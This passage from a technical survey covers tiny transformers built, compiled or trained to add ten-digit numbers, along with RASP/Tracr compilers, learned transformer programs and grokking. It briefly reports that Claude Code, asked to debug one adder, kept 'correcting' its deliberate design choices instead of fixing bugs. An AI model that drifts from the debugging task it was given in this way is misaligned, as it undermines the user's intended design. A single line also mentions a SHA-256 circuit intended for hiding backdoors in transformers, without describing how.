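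| 31 | Arch222 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Rotary encoding finds the digits; most of the attention output matrix is zero |
| 28 | jacobli99 | 1 | 2 | 5 | MLP weights shared; one value copied across a matrix |
| 27 | Wonderfall | 1 | 2 | 1 | Queries share weights with keys, and values with outputs; the MLP reuses attention weights |
| 20 | yieldthought | 1 | 2 | 1 | No weights in the normalisation; embedding reused for output |
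| 12 | lokimorty | 1 | 2 | 1 | A formula generates the embedding; few non-zero weights in attention and the MLP |
| 10 | lokimorty | 1 | 2 | 1 | Gate weights derived from other weights; carry constants merged |

Different people built most of these adders, so a row isn't always an edited version of the one above, but some pairs can be compared more directly. An earlier entry by the contestant jacobli99 had 93 parameters, with the same width, five heads and four hidden units as the one with 28. Leaving out zeros and sharing weights therefore removed 65 parameters without making the network any smaller. The two entries by lokimorty also have the same shape. To remove the last two parameters, lokimorty used an algebraic identity to get the MLP's gate from weights already in the model, and merged the numbers that handle the carry into one.

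The 33-parameter entry is halfway between the two approaches. It uses ALiBi and 64-bit numbers, as Litzenberger's does, but only to find the carry. It also uses one of its three heads to cancel the input digit, which would otherwise stay in the residual stream and interfere with the answer. Every entry in the table with 31 or fewer parameters uses rotary encoding to find the digits, and none of their descriptions mentions 64-bit numbers.

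The entries with 27 parameters or fewer all use a period of 19. If they work like the period-11 designs, their input format puts the two digits of a column 19 positions apart. A designer can arrange this by adding more zeros between the numbers, which doesn't affect the parameter count.

*Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder (<100 params)*, by Arch222, describes a 22-parameter adder with the same width and number of heads as the 31-parameter entry. Its heads collect the digits of the current and previous columns, and its MLP uses thresholds for the carry and the overflow, as in the worked example. It also reserves one large constant in every embedding, much like place 4 above, to keep normalisation stable. If a large constant dominates the vector's size, normalisation scales the digits by nearly the same amount whatever they are. The adder got all 100,000 test sums right, but it doesn't support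 numbers longer than ten digits.

An AI tool may have found the weights of a "hand-coded" adder. Arch222 credits the 22-parameter version entirely to Codex, and the AdderBoard table names AI tools for several other constructed entries. Litzenberger wrote the 36-parameter adder with almost no help from AI. When asked to debug it, Claude Code seemed to focus more on "correcting" the model's deliberate oddities than on fixing bugs.

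### Five parameters

In October 2026, an AI agent designed the five-parameter adder that Ganesan reports. The agent started from the contest rules, with no earlier model to improve, and took 8 minutes at a cost of $1.05. Its adder has the same input layout and pair of heads as the worked example, and differs mainly in treating digits as angles.

The embedding of digit d is a single number, ωd, where ω is a tenth of a full turn, or 36°. The other four parameters are the attention scale λ = 60, a gain g = 2, a carry threshold β = 1.5ω and a sharpness κ = 30. The model computes each answer digit as follows:

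1. The sum head averages the embeddings of the current column's two digits. Multiplying by g gives the angle ωt.
2. The carry head produces ω(p − z)/3. In units of ω, this is 0 or −1/3 without a carry, and 3 or 10/3 with one.
3. A sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1, compares this value with β, which is halfway between 0 and 3ω. The result is the carry c. With a sharpness of 30, it differs from exactly 0 or 1 by less than one part in a trillion.
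4. The score of digit k is cos(ωt + ωc − ωk), and the highest score wins.

The cosine makes the second threshold unnecessary because it repeats after a full turn of ten digits, so the model subtracts ten automatically. In the second step of 57 + 68, the total is 12, and 12 × 36° is 432°, the same direction as 72°, the angle for the digit 2. Digit 2 therefore scores 1, and digits 1 and 3 both score about 0.81. The worked example needed two ReLU units and the numbers 82, 89 and 10/7 to subtract ten.

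This seems to contradict the earlier result that a table of width 1 can't select all ten digits. That result applies when the score is an ordinary product of two numbers. Here, the score is

cos(x − ωk) = cos x · cos ωk + sin x · sin ωk

where x is the total angle. The right-hand side is the dot product of two points on a circle, so the read-out really works in two dimensions, although it stores only one number. A full circle also doesn't make sums ambiguous, as it would in Zarechnev's adder, because Ganesan's adder averages the angles as plain numbers before the cosine wraps them round.

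Ganesan's description of the carry head doesn't explain where the minus sign comes from. An average of p's two digits and z would be (p + z)/3, with a plus sign. The worked example gets the minus sign by subtracting the current digit twice, but the five listed values don't obviously include a factor for this.

The adder solved all 10,010 problems with each of three random seeds, and Ganesan submitted it to AdderBoard. A second agent in the same session independently found a six-parameter design. It uses a ReLU instead of the cosine to wrap totals of ten or more back to a single digit, which may be why it needs the extra parameter.

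Two more merges look possible from Ganesan's description. The sharpness of the carry gate only has to be large, so it could equal the attention scale, 60. The carry threshold could be any value between 0 and 3ω that isn't close to either, so it could be ω itself. The gate's error would still be below one part in a trillion, and the model would have only three distinct values: ω, 60 and 2. AdderBoard counts shared values once, so this adder might qualify with three parameters, even though the circuit would be almost the same.

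### What a construction proves

A construction proves that the architecture can represent ten-digit addition, so its parameter count, under whatever counting rule applies, is an upper limit on the number needed. It doesn't rule out a smaller circuit, and each record in the table above was beaten when someone found another pair of numbers to merge.

Setting an adding circuit's weights by hand does not show that training would find them. Papailiopoulos says constructed adders can be so much smaller than trained ones because training does not have to find their weights. In April 2026, the smallest constructed adder on AdderBoard had 10 parameters, and the smallest trained one had 62.

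Liu designed an adding network on paper and also trained one, replacing attention with short convolutions, which are weighted sums over neighbouring positions. The design on paper needed three convolution weights in the proportions 0.01, 0.1 and 1, plus five ReLU units, three for the answer digit and two for the carry. Liu estimated the total at around ten parameters. In practice, weights of such different sizes are hard to learn, and a ReLU unit can get stuck at zero if it starts with unlucky values. The network that Liu trained successfully had 181 parameters.

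The trained network resembled the design. In its first block, the convolution weights were roughly in the ratio 1:10:100, and the two digits of each column had similar weights. Training found the place values that Liu had worked out by hand, but only in a network many times larger. This is one example, and the network isn't a standard transformer, but it suggests that extra parameters can help training find a solution even if the solution doesn't need them.

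The five-parameter adder shows why a compact design can be hard to train. Suppose every weight is correct except the carry threshold, which starts at 4ω instead of 1.5ω. The carry head's output never exceeds (10/3)ω, so the gate stays almost shut for every input. The gradient of the carry with respect to the threshold is then at most about 0.0001, and for many inputs it is hundreds of times smaller. The gate's sharpness makes the finished circuit reliable, but it also removes most of the gradient that training would use to correct the threshold.

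Litzenberger doubts that training could feasibly find the 36-parameter adder. Its scores are so large that they would probably make training unstable, its ALiBi head is unusual, and almost nobody trains models with 64-bit numbers. Litzenberger expects training could find something analogous, but that only some addition algorithms are suitable for learning by gradient descent.

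## Compiling programs into transformer weights

Each adder in the previous section has weights that a person or an AI tool chose for one task. A compiler produces weights automatically from any program written in a suitable language. This saves work, but the resulting models are much larger than the task requires.

### A language shaped like a transformer

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing. Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per position. A program starts with two of them, the input tokens and their positions (called indices), and builds others using three main kinds of operation:

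- An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from other values at that position, as an MLP does.
- Select compares a value at each position with a value at every other position, using a rule such as "equal" or "less than". The result is a grid of yes-or-no answers, which corresponds to an attention pattern.
- Aggregate averages a variable over the positions selected, as a head does with its values.

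At each position, the program below computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The last column gives the part of the transformer that each line becomes.

| Line of the program | Result for the input x a c x | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1, 0, 0, 1 | First MLP |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Each position selects itself and all earlier ones | Query and key matrices of a head in the second attention layer |
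| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | Value and output matrices of the same head |

The source code shows which heads have a fixed attention pattern. Here, `select` compares only positions, so the pattern is the same for every input. A program that counts repeated letters would use `select(tokens, tokens, ==)`, so its attention pattern would depend on the text.

RASP has no loops that run until a condition holds, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A RASP program therefore shows how many layers and heads are enough for its task. Weiss and colleagues' tool computes this layout but doesn't produce weights.

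### From program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied the missing compiler. Its output is a standard transformer without normalisation, which it builds in six steps:

1. Trace the program and draw a graph with one node per operation.
2. List every value that each variable could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. Translate each node separately, turning elementwise operations into MLPs and each select–aggregate pair into an attention head.
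4. Assign these components to layers, so that the model computes every variable before it needs it.
5. Give each variable its own directions in the residual stream.
6. Fill in the weight matrices.

The list in step 2 determines the model's width. Tracr stores a categorical variable as a one-hot vector, with one dimension for each possible value, a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable needs one dimension, but `select` works only on categorical variables, so tokens and positions are always one-hot.

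The model for the program above has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and only two hold values the program computes, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Tracr reserves these dimensions in every layer, even those that don't use them. The matrices are mostly zeros because each component reads only a few dimensions and writes to one or a few others. Two of the model's four layers also do nothing, because layers must alternate between attention and MLP, starting with attention, and this program needs an MLP first.

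Softmax weights must sum to one, so an attention head has to attend to something even when a select chooses no position. Tracr adds a start token for the head to attend to in that case. The start token also lets Tracr count selected positions. If a head attends equally to the start token and to w selected positions, the start token's share is 1/(1 + w), from which an MLP can recover w. Litzenberger's adder gets the length of its input in much the same way.

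### Squeezing a compiled model

Trained networks don't give every variable its own directions, so Lindner and colleagues tested what happens when the variables in a compiled model have to share directions. They added one matrix, W, that maps the wide residual stream to a narrower one. Every component writes through W and reads through its transpose. They trained only W, penalising errors in the final output and any difference from the original model's output at each layer.

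The 14-dimensional model still worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions, but got worse with fewer. Lindner and colleagues examined a version with 8 dimensions to see where each of the original 14 had gone:

- The three variables that the task depends on, which are the input dimension for x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly kept dimensions to themselves.
- The input dimensions for the other letters disappeared, since the program only needs to know whether a letter is x.
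- The position dimensions overlapped, which is superposition. Overlap does little harm here because only one position dimension is active at a time.
- The input dimension for x and `is_x` shared part of their space, presumably because they carry nearly the same information.

The overlap between positions matches earlier findings about superposition in simpler networks. The overlap between `is_x` and its input was new, because earlier toy models didn't have variables computed from one another.

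A second program sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. A second head then moves each number to its place. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for the target place. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot vector, whereas the compressed model seems to store it as a single number.

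The compressed model therefore appears to follow the same steps but represent an intermediate result differently. This makes the compiler's labels unreliable, since a direction labelled "place 3" may no longer represent place 3. The representation changed even though training could change only W and the loss discouraged such differences, so less restricted training could easily change more.

### Later compilers and benchmarks

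Compiled models are useful for testing interpretability methods because the algorithm each one implements is known. *TracrBench* (2024) provides 121 of them, compiled from programs written by people or language models, though the language models struggled with the harder programs. *TracrBench* also warns against developing new methods on these models, because their weights are much sparser than those of trained transformers and their matrices differ in rank. Hand-designed and trained networks can also use different algorithms for the same task. In a comment on *Teaser*, a forum post about hard-coding transformers, one reader described coding a network by hand for a grid-world task and finding that gradient descent learned a very different algorithm.

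*InterpBench* (2024) addresses unrealistic weights by training 86 transformers to implement known circuits. On these models, ACDC, an automatic circuit finder, identified the true circuits substantially better than the older subnetwork probing, but no better than a gradient-based method. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise gives Tracr's models more realistic weights before comparing explanations of them.

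Newer compilers relax some of Tracr's restrictions. *ALTA* (2024) focuses on models that reuse the same weights in every layer, and includes an interpreter that runs a program without compiling it. ALTA still has limited support for numerical computation. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modifies ALTA's compiler so that compiled programs need fewer weights, partly by storing a two-valued variable in one dimension instead of two.

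Other papers put compiled programs inside existing language models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a language model to reproduce the internal vectors of a compiled one. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) writes exact circuits into a pretrained model without training, using matrices in which fewer than 0.06% of the entries are non-zero. It points out that RASP and Tracr assume MLP biases, absolute positions and no normalisation, whereas many current models have rotary positions, normalisation and no biases. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on QwenPU, a compiler that puts a processor into the open model Qwen3.5-4B, but inserts a small trained network instead.

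### Training a model that prints as code

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) reverses compilation by training transformers under constraints that guarantee they can be translated into Python. As in Tracr, each variable has its own dimensions. Each attention head must choose one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It also learns a rule that matches each value of the query variable with exactly one value of the key variable, and copies from the closest matching position. Other heads count matches instead of copying. Each MLP reads two variables, so a lookup table can describe it completely.

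Gradient descent can't make discrete choices directly, so each choice starts as a weighted mixture of the options. The temperature falls from 3 to 0.01 during training, which concentrates the weight on one option. After training, keeping only the option with the most weight for each choice makes the translation to code exact.

One head in a trained sorting program attends to a 1 when the query is at an early position and to a 4 when it is at a later one. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, since small numbers belong near the start, but it isn't a sorting algorithm. The program combines many such rules.

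Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained new models on the same tasks, plus two kinds of addition. They also measured how often the whole answer was right. The table shows the best model for each task before they made any improvements.

| Task | Tokens right, Friedman and colleagues | Lines of Python after pruning | Tokens right, Lee and colleagues | Whole answers right, Lee and colleagues |
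|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | 99.8% | 713 | 99.96% | 99.8% |
| Count each token | 100% | 160 | 100% | 100% |
| Count tokens that are equally common | 98.4% | 423 | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Sort | 99.8% | 635 | 100% | 100% |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 666 | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Balanced brackets, one type | 99.3% | 892 | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Balanced brackets, two types | 99.1% | 733 | 99.4% | 95.8% |
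| Add numbers of one or two digits | – | – | 75.1% | 2.7% |
| The same, with letters marking digit positions | – | – | 91.5% | 39.7% |

These tasks are small, with inputs of at most 8 tokens in most cases and 16 for brackets. When Friedman and colleagues doubled the length and vocabulary of the smaller tasks, the programs' accuracy fell, in the worst case to more than 50 percentage points below a standard transformer's. The method did better at recognising names in news articles, where the program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer.

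Friedman and colleagues attributed the failures more to training than to the constraints, since they could write correct programs that training didn't find. They tested this on reversing sequences of up to 16 tokens. A two-layer model trained from random weights got about 24% of tokens right. When they set the attention choices and the MLP's inputs by hand and let training find the rest, two runs out of three reached 99.9%. When they left only the second head's matching rule to training, accuracy fell to between 19% and 40%. The attention patterns were therefore the hard part to learn, at least under these discrete constraints, which favours fixing them in advance when the task allows it.

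Making the choices discrete can also reduce the accuracy of a model that has learned well. Partway through training, one of Lee and colleagues' addition models got 90.5% of sums right while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted from it got only 14.2% right. With better training data, larger models and other changes, the best final addition model reached 76.3% on numbers of at most two digits. Lee and colleagues' own hand-written program for n-digit addition needs n + 2 layers because the model produces all the answer digits at once and must pass carries from layer to layer.

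Readable code helped Lee and colleagues find some errors. A counting program with perfect test accuracy answered 6 when the input contained seven 4s. It had counted seven correctly, but no training example had 7 as an answer, so 7 wasn't among its possible outputs. The frequency-ranking programs were much harder to follow. Each had more than 2,000 lines and 96 attention and MLP components. The researchers could explain individual mistakes but not the full algorithm.

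In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extract programs from models trained without such constraints. They first rewrite the model as an equivalent program in a dialect of RASP, assuming that a linear operation can replace normalisation. The program's size grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they prune it and accept the result if it matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. This often produced short, readable programs for small models that could handle inputs longer than those in training, but it failed for models that couldn't handle longer inputs.

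### SHA-256 by hand

*Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* describes a much larger constructed circuit that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. The author had already written the function in RASP and wanted to use the circuit in a scheme for hiding backdoors in transformers.

Tracr accepts only part of RASP and couldn't compile the SHA-256 program as first written. For example, it doesn't let a program join two selects with "or". The author rewrote the code to get around these restrictions, but on inputs longer than about 400 tokens, numerical errors made 1s and 0s indistinguishable. That limit is too low for SHA-256, which processes blocks of 512 bits. The post doesn't identify the cause of the errors, but averaging may contribute. A single 1 among 400 selected positions becomes 0.0025, and to tell a count of 400 from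 401, Tracr has to distinguish two numbers that differ by about 0.000006.

The author therefore built the circuit by hand, adapting an addition transformer by Ben Newhouse. Each position holds one bit of each variable, and each variable has one dimension, called a register. A ReLU unit can combine two bits a and b:

a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)

Attention heads shift a register along the sequence by comparing positions on a circle, as in the period-11 adders. The circle here has 1,000 steps, so moving one step from the peak lowers the cosine by only about 0.00002. To separate neighbouring positions, the heads multiply the scores by 10¹⁰, whereas Ganesan's adder needs a scale of only 60.

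To add two 32-bit numbers, the circuit adds every column at once without carrying, works out the carries, shifts them by one column and adds them in. A carry can create another carry, and the circuit can't check whether any remain, so it repeats these steps 32 times. The small adders avoid the extra layers this repetition requires by writing one digit per run of the model.

The author also wrote a simple compiler that replaces each instruction with the matching layers. The full program expands to 26,000 lines of Python, and its output for "hello world" was the correct SHA-256 hash. The post shows only this one complete test, but SHA-256 scrambles its input so thoroughly that a mistake in almost any step would probably have changed the result.

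### Agents that write weights

AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), Mehta, Singh and colleagues asked Claude models to write transformer weights for 13 algorithmic tasks, without training. All 26 runs with Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. The agent usually found a correct model early and spent most of the run shrinking it, from about 3,400 parameters to about 200 on average. The smallest accurate models written by Opus 5.5 had a median of 166 parameters, compared with 41,600 for those written by the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5.

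One of these models finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It repeatedly replaces A and B with |A − B| and the smaller of the two, until one of them is zero. Each step needs only three ReLU units, for example ReLU(A − B), ReLU(B − A) and ReLU(A). The model repeats the same block 1,000 times, which is just enough for the slowest three-digit cases, such as 999 and 1. Because the repetitions share parameters, the model has few of them, but it still does a lot of computation.

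Mehta and colleagues also had Opus describe each model in at most 200 words and asked a fresh session to rebuild it from the description. Every rebuilt algorithmic model was 100% accurate, with an average of 1.74 times as many parameters as the original. Without a description, the ratio was 2,043. The descriptions therefore conveyed the compact design as well as the task, though Opus was also the model reading them.

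Language-model agents do less well outside small, well-defined tasks. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models wrote networks that play a game. One network had 815 non-zero weights out of 20,486, but ordinary programs written by the same models scored higher. *WeightBench* (2026) found that language models could write working control networks from scratch but weren't precise enough to repair or compress large language models safely.

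### Separate variables or shared ones

If Tracr compiled a ten-digit adder with 12 tokens and 34 positions, the residual stream would need at least 46 dimensions just to represent the tokens and positions. The column-by-column adder worked through earlier has a width of 6. The sum of two digits can take 19 values, so a compiler would need another 19 dimensions to store it as a category. The hand-built adder stores the sum in one dimension and later overwrites it with the answer digit.

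The extra width adds fewer parameters than it seems to. Tracr's token and position tables would together have 46 × 46 = 2,116 cells, but they would form an identity matrix, which Litzenberger's counting rule treats as free. A compiled model can therefore have many parameters by a dense count but few by a unique count. Its width keeps variables in separate dimensions, so each dimension has one meaning in every layer.

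Minimal adders give up this separation to save both width and parameters. Zarechnev's adder, for example, uses its 2 × 5 matrix for three jobs, whereas a compiler like Tracr would build a separate matrix for each.

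## Training small circuits from random weights

Training gradually finds weights that a designer or a compiler would set directly. It starts from random weights, then repeatedly measures the model's error on a batch of sums and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The starting weights depend on a number called the seed. In a model this small, one seed may produce a perfect adder while another produces a model that never learns to carry.

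### From 6,080 parameters to 62

Papailiopoulos lists 19 trained adders on AdderBoard. These seven show how the parameter count fell to 122:

| Parameters | Sums right | Width | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,080 | 100% | 16 | Starting point, with two layers |
| 1,644 | 99.04% | – | One layer; pairs of digits as single tokens |
| 777 | 99.69% | 7 | Tied embeddings, no MLP biases, a curriculum |
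| 456 | 100% | 7 | Low-rank factors; keys tied to values |
| 311 | 99.999% | 4 | Similar factors in a narrower network |
| 234 | 99.91% | 6 | A four-number formula for positions |
| 122 | 99.95% | 3 | Rotary positions |

A curriculum is a schedule that starts with easy examples, such as short numbers, and adds harder ones later. A low-rank factorisation replaces a matrix with the product of two thin ones. At rank 3, an m × n matrix needs 3(m + n) parameters instead of mn. A 7 × 14 MLP matrix needs 63 parameters instead of 98, and a table of 34 positions at width 7 needs 123 instead of 238.

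Papailiopoulos calls rank-3 factors the key trick for trained models. These factors save much less at width 4, where they shrink the table of positions only from 136 numbers to 114 and would increase a 4 × 4 matrix from 16 numbers to 24. The drop from 456 parameters to 311 therefore probably comes more from the narrower network than from the factors.

Several researchers had seen accuracy drop sharply below about 800 parameters. The drop must have come from the models and training recipes of the time, since entries with 512 and 491 parameters got more than 99.9% of sums right.

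When keys and values share a matrix, a head uses the same vector to set how much it reads from a position and to supply the content it reads. This sharing seems to do little harm even on tasks other than addition. Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026) compared several ways of sharing attention matrices and found that this one preserves quality, because keys and values can occupy similar spaces.

The 122-parameter entry stores no positions. Its rotary encoding has a head size of 4, so it rotates two pairs of coordinates, normally one by 1 radian per position and the other by 1/√θ, where θ is a hyperparameter. With the common choice of θ = 10,000, the slower pair takes 628 positions to complete a rotation. This entry sets θ to 3, which gives a period of 2π√3, or about 10.9 positions, almost exactly the distance of 11 between the two digits of a column. θ therefore supplies most of the column spacing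 without being included in the parameter count, whether or not someone chose its value for this reason.

From there, a contestant called tbukic brought the parameter count down to 62 in small steps. The shapes that Papailiopoulos lists account for every total exactly, if the embedding table has ten rows and the model normalises its queries and keys as Qwen3 does:

| Parameters | Change from the row above | Effect on the count |
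|---|---|---|
| 122 | – | – |
| 101 | The query matrix, transposed, also serves as the output matrix; two hidden units instead of three | −12 and −9 |
| 89 | One matrix for keys and values | −12 |
| 86 | Two normalisation steps share their weights | −3 |
| 83 | The last normalisation step shares them too | −3 |
| 62 | A three-parameter arc replaces the embedding table; the normalisation weights are separate again | −27 and +6 |

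Sharing the normalisation weights in the last version would leave 56 parameters, if it still learned to add.

Not all entries in this ranking start from random weights. The contestant ryanyord made a 275-parameter adder by compressing the trained 311-parameter adder. Several of tbukic's entries needed extra rounds of targeted fine-tuning after the main training run.

The smallest trained adder so far appears to be Zarechnev's 57-parameter model from March 2026. AdderBoard's April listing still ranked tbukic's 62-parameter model first and an earlier 67-parameter version of Zarechnev's model second. Paradigm's rules call for a trained model, but its seven validation checks examine only the submitted file, not where the weights came from, so its ranking can't show which trained adder is smallest.

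### The 57 parameters of MicroAdder

Zarechnev published the model, MicroAdder, with its code and training command. The project's front page describes the write-up as "not a real scientific paper" but the result of a weekend project. The model got all 10,010 test sums right.

Its residual stream has five numbers per position, two for the digit and three for its position. The last column of this table shows how many numbers the same network would have if every table and matrix were separate and written out in full.

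| Component | Trained parameters | Written out in full |
|---|---|---|
| Digit arc, for input and output | 3 | 40 |
| Positions | 6 | 42 |
| Queries and keys | 13 | 24 |
| Values, second MLP layer and output projection | 10 | 30 |
| Attention output | 10 | 25 |
| First MLP layer | 10 | 10 |
| Normalisation | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 57 | 186 |

The input has the lowest digit first, and the two digits of a column share a position vector with the answer digit below them. For column i, counting from 0, the fixed spiral described earlier gives the vector

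(3.5 cos(2πi/10), 3.5 sin(2πi/10), 0.15i)

The first two coordinates place the ten columns on a circle, 36° apart, and the third rises slowly. The six trained position parameters belong to the eleventh answer digit and to the equals sign, where the model outputs the first answer digit.

The three parameters for the eleventh digit's position may be unnecessary. In a causal model, a token's position vector can only affect what comes after that token. If the code follows the layout that Zarechnev describes, these parameters affect only the end token, which an adder with fixed-length answers could omit.

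Attention reads only the three position coordinates, and one 4 × 3 matrix produces both queries and keys. On its own, this would make the scores symmetric. To write the answer digit for column 4, the model works from the digit it has just written in column 3, so column 3 must attend to column 4. With symmetric scores, column 4 would give column 3 an equally high score, when it should attend to column 5. Kayyam and colleagues also reported that a shared query and key matrix breaks the direction of attention.

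MicroAdder fixes this with one more parameter, an angle by which it rotates each query before comparing it with the keys. The trained angle was 28.0°. If the matrix left the circle of columns undistorted, each query would point 28° ahead of its own column, 8° from the next column and 44° from the one after that. A separate key matrix would have added 12 parameters instead of 1. In the 67-parameter version, the angle was −29.4°. The sign can be positive or negative because the matrix can mirror the circle.

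The digits have no effect on this attention pattern. Normalisation could have made it depend on them, because it divides the position coordinates by the size of the whole vector, including the digit's part. But all ten digit vectors on the arc are equally long, so the divisor is the same for each. The routing MicroAdder learned is therefore as fixed after training as the hand-designed ones.

The 2 × 5 matrix P serves as the value projection, the second MLP layer and the output projection. Sharing P between the second MLP layer and the output projection limits what the MLP can do, because the output step reads what each hidden unit writes through the same row of P. Since the normalisation weights in between are positive, a unit with a positive value always raises its own output coordinate. Zarechnev sees this as an advantage because it forces the MLP to write into the directions that the output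 uses, instead of having to learn them.

The attention output is a rank-1 matrix, so attention can add only one number to the stream at each position, always in the same direction. The hand-built circuit described earlier used two heads to deliver two numbers, one for the current column and one for the carry. One number could still be enough, because that circuit's second threshold acted on 9t + u, which combines the current column's sum with the evidence for a carry. A head could produce most of 9t + u by giving the previous column about a ninth of the current column's weight.

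### Grokking

MicroAdder's accuracy didn't rise steadily during training. Zarechnev describes a typical run for models of this kind:

| Steps | Digits or sums right |
|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 50–70% of digits, almost no whole sums |
| About 20,000 to 40,000 | Whole sums jump from 0% to over 90% within a few thousand steps |
| 40,000 to 80,000 | Whole sums swing between 50% and 100% |
| After 80,000 | Whole sums reach 100% and stay there |

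Researchers call such a jump grokking, a term that usually refers to a model first memorising its training examples and generalising much later. In a run published as 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a one-layer transformer trained on half of the 2,809 pairs of whole numbers below 53 learned to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 53. It got over 99% of the training pairs right after 93 passes through the data, but needed 1,637 passes to get 90% of the other pairs right.

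In the first stage, which Zarechnev also calls memorisation, the 57-parameter model more likely learns part of the rule. Its parameters hold 1,824 bits, enough to memorise only about 53 ten-digit sums. A model that adds every column correctly but never carries would get about 55% of digits right on random pairs and only one whole sum in 400, which fits the first stage well.

Measuring whole-sum accuracy also makes the jump look more sudden, because all eleven digits of an answer must be right. If errors were independent, a model with 70% of digits right would get 2% of sums right, and one with 99% would get about 90%. The interactive page *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* shows digit accuracy rising slowly in the earlier version, while whole-sum accuracy jumps at around step 46,000.

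### Training on carries

Random pairs of ten-digit numbers rarely produce long carries when added. A carry that starts in the ones column and crosses all nine others, as in 9999999999 + 1, occurs in about one pair in two billion. Zarechnev therefore filled much of the early training data with sums that have many carries and later phased them out.

At first, carry-heavy sums made up 30% of the examples, and the program removed them once the model got more than 90% of digits right. With a larger share, this rule made training cycle, because accuracy fell each time the program removed the sums, which brought them back until accuracy rose again. The new schedule starts at 80% and reduces the share linearly to zero, regardless of accuracy. For the models with 57 and 67 parameters, the reduction runs from step 15,000 to step 45,000.

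About one seed in ten succeeded at 75 parameters with the old schedule, while all three seeds succeeded at 74 with the new one. If the true success rate were still 10%, three successes in a row would happen only once in a thousand tries, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But three seeds are too few to show that the new schedule always works, since all three would succeed one time in eight even if it failed half the time. Zarechnev also changed the share and the phase-out rule together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The published results list one successful seed for the 57-parameter model.

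Accuracy jumped at step 44,000 in the 57-parameter model and at about step 46,000 in the 67-parameter one, close to step 45,000, when the last carry-heavy sums disappear from the training data. The models may have learned to carry much earlier and become accurate on random sums once their training data consisted of random sums. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was also falling at the time and could also explain the jumps.

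Training got easier in other respects as the model shrank. The 74-parameter version needed 120,000 steps, and the program had to reduce weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero at every step) once it detected grokking. The 57-parameter version used constant decay and 60,000 steps, which took about five minutes on one GPU. Zarechnev thinks the shorter run helped because the learning rate falls sooner, which keeps the model near a good solution once it has found one.

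### Constraints that failed in wider models

Zarechnev started from a 242-parameter adder by the contestant JackCai1206 and reduced it to 57 parameters in twelve steps. Between steps, Zarechnev looked for patterns in the trained weights and built them into the next version. For example, the 74-parameter model had a fifth query dimension whose weights were all close to zero, so Zarechnev removed it from the next version.

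Several restrictions that failed at width 6 worked at width 5:

| Restriction | Width 6, 170 parameters | Width 5, 57 to 74 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One set of normalisation weights | Failed, with 61.5% accuracy | Works |
| Rank-1 attention output | Failed, with 0.08% accuracy | Works |
| No biases in the MLP | Training failed without them | Works |
| Value projection tied to output | Failed, with 94% error | Works |

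Zarechnev concludes that nobody could have planned the route in advance and that every assumption needs testing again at each size. It is less clear whether narrowness itself helped, because the step from width 6 to width 5 also replaced two attention heads with one, reduced the vocabulary from 14 tokens to 10, and put the digits on a curve. The change in heads could easily explain why a rank-1 output started to work. With two heads, a rank-1 output merges their results into a single number, so the model can't use one head for the digits and the other for the carry.

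Inspecting the weights wasn't always a good guide either. In a model with separate matrices, the value and output projections had a cosine similarity of −0.30, which suggested that tying them would fail. Tying them worked anyway, because the model learned a different solution. The last step, which gave P its third role, changed the solution again. The largest normalisation weight moved from one of the digit coordinates in the 67-parameter model to the slowly rising position coordinate in the 57-parameter model.

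### Why trained adders are larger

Zarechnev compared the 57 parameters with constructed adders of 36 to 40 and described the gap as "the price SGD pays for not knowing the solution in advance". (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training method.) The ratio depends heavily on which adders one compares:

| Trained | Constructed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 57, Zarechnev | 40, an early hand-coded entry | 1.4 |
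| 57, Zarechnev | 36, Litzenberger | 1.6 |
| 62, tbukic | 10, lokimorty | 6.2 |
| 57, Zarechnev | 5, Ganesan | 11.4 |

Zarechnev called 36 to 40 parameters the representational floor, but that was only the smallest size designers had reached. The gap between trained and constructed models seemed to be closing in March 2026 because the trained models were getting smaller. It then widened because the constructed models shrank much faster.

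The comparison with 36 is also between very different designs. Litzenberger's adder has two layers, computes a running sum in 64-bit arithmetic, and uses a modified softmax. The adders by tbukic and lokimorty are much more alike. Both have one layer, one head and two hidden units, and follow the design of Qwen3. Leaving out normalisation, and assuming ten-row embedding tables, the trained network has 96 cells in its tables and matrices, twice as many as the constructed one's 48, while their parameter counts differ by a factor of 6.2.

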